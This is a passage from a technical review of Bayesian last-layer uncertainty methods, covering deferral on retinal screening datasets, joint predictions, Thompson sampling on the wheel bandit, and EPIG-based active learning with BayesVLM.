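The best deferral result came from the same SNGP-style head, which deferred the 73 cases with the highest predictive entropy, about 20% of the total. Among the 293 cases it kept, there were no false negatives, accuracy was 95.2% and specificity (the share of healthy cases it cleared) was 91.5%. These figures imply that 14 of the original 33 mistakes remained. Deferring 73 cases at random would have removed about 7 mistakes, while deferring by entropy removed 19, so entropy was a useful signal. Only 3 of those 19 were false negatives, however.

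The workload is similar under both policies. With the lower threshold, the head flags 154 referable and 67 healthy patients, 221 in total. With deferral, it flags 143 patients and passes another 73 to a person, 216 in total. The advantage of deferral is that a person checks the 73 doubtful photographs before any of those patients has to see a specialist.

Deferring by entropy didn't require a Bayesian head. With two classes, it means deferring every case whose probability lies in a band around 0.5, which a softmax head can also do. Mardhani reports no deferral results for the softmax head, so the study doesn't establish how much the distribution over weights improved deferral. The SNGP-style head also had the highest AUROC, but a deterministic head on the same random cosine features might have matched it.

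### The second retinal dataset

DDR is a larger and harder collection, with 8,765 training and 1,878 validation photographs. Mardhani trained new softmax and variational heads on it, so the DDR results for these heads test whether the method works on a second dataset. Only the SNGP-style head was transferred from APTOS to DDR without retraining.

The softmax head missed 188 of 844 referable cases and raised 199 false alarms. The variational head selected by sensitivity missed 129 but raised 307 false alarms, so it made more mistakes overall. When each head used its best threshold, the average of sensitivity and specificity was nearly the same, at 0.792 for the softmax head and 0.795 and 0.784 for the two variational heads. At 0.03, the threshold needed to eliminate false negatives, both the temperature-scaled softmax head and the variational head flagged nearly everybody, raising 928 and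 979 false alarms respectively.

Deferral still helped, though less than on APTOS. The table shows the mistakes left after the variational head selected by sensitivity deferred 20% of cases, with different scores used to choose which ones. The random row is the expected result of deferring cases at random.

| Score for deferral | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 129 | 307 |
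| Random | 103 | 246 |
| Confidence or entropy | 72 | 194 |
| Variance of the probability | 75 | 224 |
| Mutual information | 83 | 223 |

Confidence and entropy give identical results because they rank two-class cases in the same order. Deferral based on either score raised accuracy from 76.8% to 82.3%, while a perfect ordering would have reached 95.9%. Both scores that isolate the disagreement between weight draws did worse. This makes sense for deferral, since an ambiguous photograph leads to mistakes even if every draw gives the same uncertain prediction. Mutual information leaves out that shared uncertainty, which makes it more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs but less useful for deferral.

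The transferred SNGP-style head failed, with an AUROC of 0.583 and 616 of the 844 referable cases missed. Deferring 20% of cases by entropy left 519 of these misses, more than the 493 expected from random deferral, while deferring by variance left 478. Mardhani didn't transfer the other heads, so the failure could be due to this head or to how the frozen features changed between the datasets.

### Predicting two labels together

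Deferral treats each case separately. A system that chooses what to try next bases its choice partly on what the result would reveal about its other options, and probabilities for single inputs don't contain that information.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a coin. One forecaster believes that each toss comes up heads with probability 2/3, independently of the others. Another believes that the coin always lands on the same side, which is heads with probability 2/3. Their forecasts for any single toss are identical, so their NLL on it is too. But the first forecaster assigns ten tails in a row a probability of about 0.00002, while the second assigns it 1/3.

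The joint log-likelihood tells them apart. For $\tau$ inputs, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y_1, \ldots, y_\tau \mid x_1, \ldots, x_\tau, \mathcal{D})\big],$$

and with $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary NLL. A Bayesian head computes the joint probability of two labels as

$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_1 \mid x_1, W)\, p(y_2 \mid x_2, W)\, p(W \mid \mathcal{D})\, dW,$$

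so the same weight draw serves both inputs, and the averaging comes after the multiplication.

In the earlier example, half of the draws give class 1 a probability of 0.95 for an input and the other half give it 0.05. If a second input has the same features, the Bayesian head's joint probability that both labels are 1 is $(0.95^2 + 0.05^2)/2 \approx 0.45$. For a deterministic head that gives each input a probability of 0.5, it is 0.25. If both labels are 1, the joint loss is 0.79 for the Bayesian head and 1.39 for the deterministic one. When the inputs are scored separately, both heads have a loss of 0.69 per input.

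In a linear head, the dependence comes from the covariance between two logits, $\phi(x_1)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x_2)$. In the two-feature head whose 100 training examples all had features $(1,1)$, inputs with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have a logit variance of 0.53, and the correlation between their logits is $-0.9$. The training data constrained the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so if one weight is larger, the other is probably smaller. A label for the first input would therefore be informative about the second, even though their feature vectors are perpendicular.

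Several shortcuts that work for single inputs lose the correlation between predictions for different inputs. Drawing the logits separately for each input, as in low-noise training, gives the right probabilities for each input but no correlation between inputs. The probit formulas and a temperature applied to averaged probabilities also give only single-input predictions. A diagonal covariance sets the correlation in the example to zero. For decisions that depend on this correlation, the head needs a covariance with off-diagonal entries and weight draws shared by all the candidate inputs.

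Wen and colleagues also give an example of a decision that goes wrong without joint predictions. A service recommends two of four films to a customer and succeeds if the customer enjoys at least one. The customer's taste is one of two weight vectors, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, with equal probability, and the films have the features $(10,-10)$, $(-10,10)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each of the last two films has a 62% chance of pleasing the customer, against 50% for each of the first two, so the last two look best individually. But the first two together please almost every customer, because each suits one of the tastes, while the last two leave about 13% with nothing they enjoy.

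*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves a stronger version: predictions that minimise the single-input log loss can lead to decisions no better than random choices. By contrast, Wen and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on an approximate joint prediction instead of the exact one lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2d}$, where $d$ is the expected KL divergence from the exact joint prediction to the approximate one.

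### Thompson sampling and the wheel bandit

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown rewards and observes only the reward of the action it takes. Regret is the reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. Thompson sampling draws one set of weights from the posterior, takes the action with the highest predicted reward under those weights, and updates the posterior with the observed reward. It therefore chooses each action with probability equal to the posterior probability that the action is best.

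That probability depends on the difference between predicted rewards, so the correlation between them matters. If two actions have the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the example above, the difference between their predicted rewards has a variance of 2. Independent draws with the same individual variances would give a difference with a variance of only 1.05, and the system would explore too little.

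Harrison and colleagues tested a VBLL for regression on the wheel bandit, a five-action problem where the best action depends on a random point in a disc. One safe action always gives a moderate reward. Each of the others gives a high reward only in its own region, and these regions shrink as a parameter $\delta$ approaches 1. A system that settles on the safe action early never finds the high rewards. The comparison method, neural-linear, applies Bayesian linear regression to a neural network's features. The table gives regret normalised to that of a random agent, over the whole run and over its last 500 steps.

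| $\delta$ | VBLL, whole run | Neural-linear, whole run | VBLL, last 500 steps | Neural-linear, last 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 1.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 2.54 | 4.32 | 2.28 | 2.18 |
| 0.95 | 4.82 | 11.4 | 4.16 | 5.44 |
| 0.99 | 24.4 | 52.6 | 21.1 | 46.4 |

VBLL had less than 60% of the neural-linear regret at every setting. Up to $\delta = 0.9$, the two were about equally good by the end, so VBLL's advantage came from losing less reward earlier. At $\delta = 0.99$, VBLL was also much better at the end, although a Bayesian linear model came fairly close to it, with a final regret of 25.4.

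The network's two hidden layers of 100 units trained throughout the run, so each method learned its own features and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the posterior. On a frozen encoder, much of the VBLL's advantage might disappear, because the neural-linear posterior would be exact and a VBLL could at best match it.

### Choosing images to label

In active learning, the system picks the examples whose labels should improve it most. A common score is BALD, the mutual information between an example's label and the weights. It ignores whether the information bears on the inputs that matter. EPIG, the expected predictive information gain, instead measures how much the label $y$ of a candidate $x$ would reveal about the label $y^*$ of a target input $x^*$:

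$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x^*}\left[\sum_{y,\,y^*} p(y, y^* \mid x, x^*) \log \frac{p(y, y^* \mid x, x^*)}{p(y \mid x)\, p(y^* \mid x^*)}\right]$$

EPIG needs the joint prediction for the candidate and the target. For the input whose draws split between 0.95 and 0.05, BALD is 0.49 nats. EPIG for that input is 0.38 nats if the only target has the same features, and zero if the target's logit is independent of the candidate's, because the label would then give no information about the target.

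Joint predictions also help a system avoid labeling duplicates. Two copies of that input each have a BALD score of 0.49, but their labels together give only 0.61 of information about the weights, so the second label adds 0.12. A system that scores examples separately and takes the top 50 may label many near-copies.

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* applies both scores to models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the class names. Its method, BayesVLM, keeps the image and text encoders fixed and puts a Kronecker-factored Laplace posterior on the last linear layer of each. It estimates the curvature from about 327,000 captioned images of the kind used in pretraining, so the posterior requires no labels from the user. BayesVLM adds 4.7% to the running time of a base-size CLIP model and 0.35% to that of a huge one.

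As a check on the probabilities, the paper compares BayesVLM with temperature scaling on seven image datasets that neither had trained on. With the base-size model, accuracy was about the same. On four of the datasets:

| Dataset | NLL, temperature | NLL, BayesVLM | ECE, temperature | ECE, BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Food-101 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
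| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 1.04 | 1.03 | 4.8% | 1.8% |

BayesVLM had a better ECE than temperature scaling, but their NLLs were nearly tied. The temperature was fitted on ImageNet, so it may not have suited the other datasets. A variance that differs between inputs might transfer better. For SigLIP, a similar model whose training data are not public, the curvature had to be estimated from substitute data, and BayesVLM had a lower ECE than the uncorrected model on only three of the seven datasets.

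The active-learning tests used images in several styles, such as art, clip art and product photographs from OfficeHome, and drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The test images all had one style, while the pool mixed styles. The system chose examples from the pool and fine-tuned only the projection layers on them. For EPIG, it also updated the posterior after each choice. The tests compared EPIG with choosing at random and choosing by the entropy of the deterministic prediction. Each of these two baselines also had a targeted version, which picks test images first and then takes their nearest neighbours in the pool.

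EPIG and BALD did better than untargeted random and entropy selection across styles and numbers of examples. Their advantage over targeted entropy was smaller. On product photographs and ImageNet sketches, the accuracies were similar, but EPIG had consistently lower NLL. The paper plots these results without tabulating them, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing examples close to the test images, which needs no posterior. EPIG also had two extra settings, a learning rate and a weight for the posterior updates, which the experimenters tuned over 16 combinations using labelled validation images from the target style. Someone with very few labels would not have such a validation set. In a further test on satellite photographs, with 200 chosen examples, there were fewer confident mistakes than with entropy selection on ordinary CLIP.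 That comparison changed both the selection rule and the way the model makes predictions, so either change could explain the improvement.
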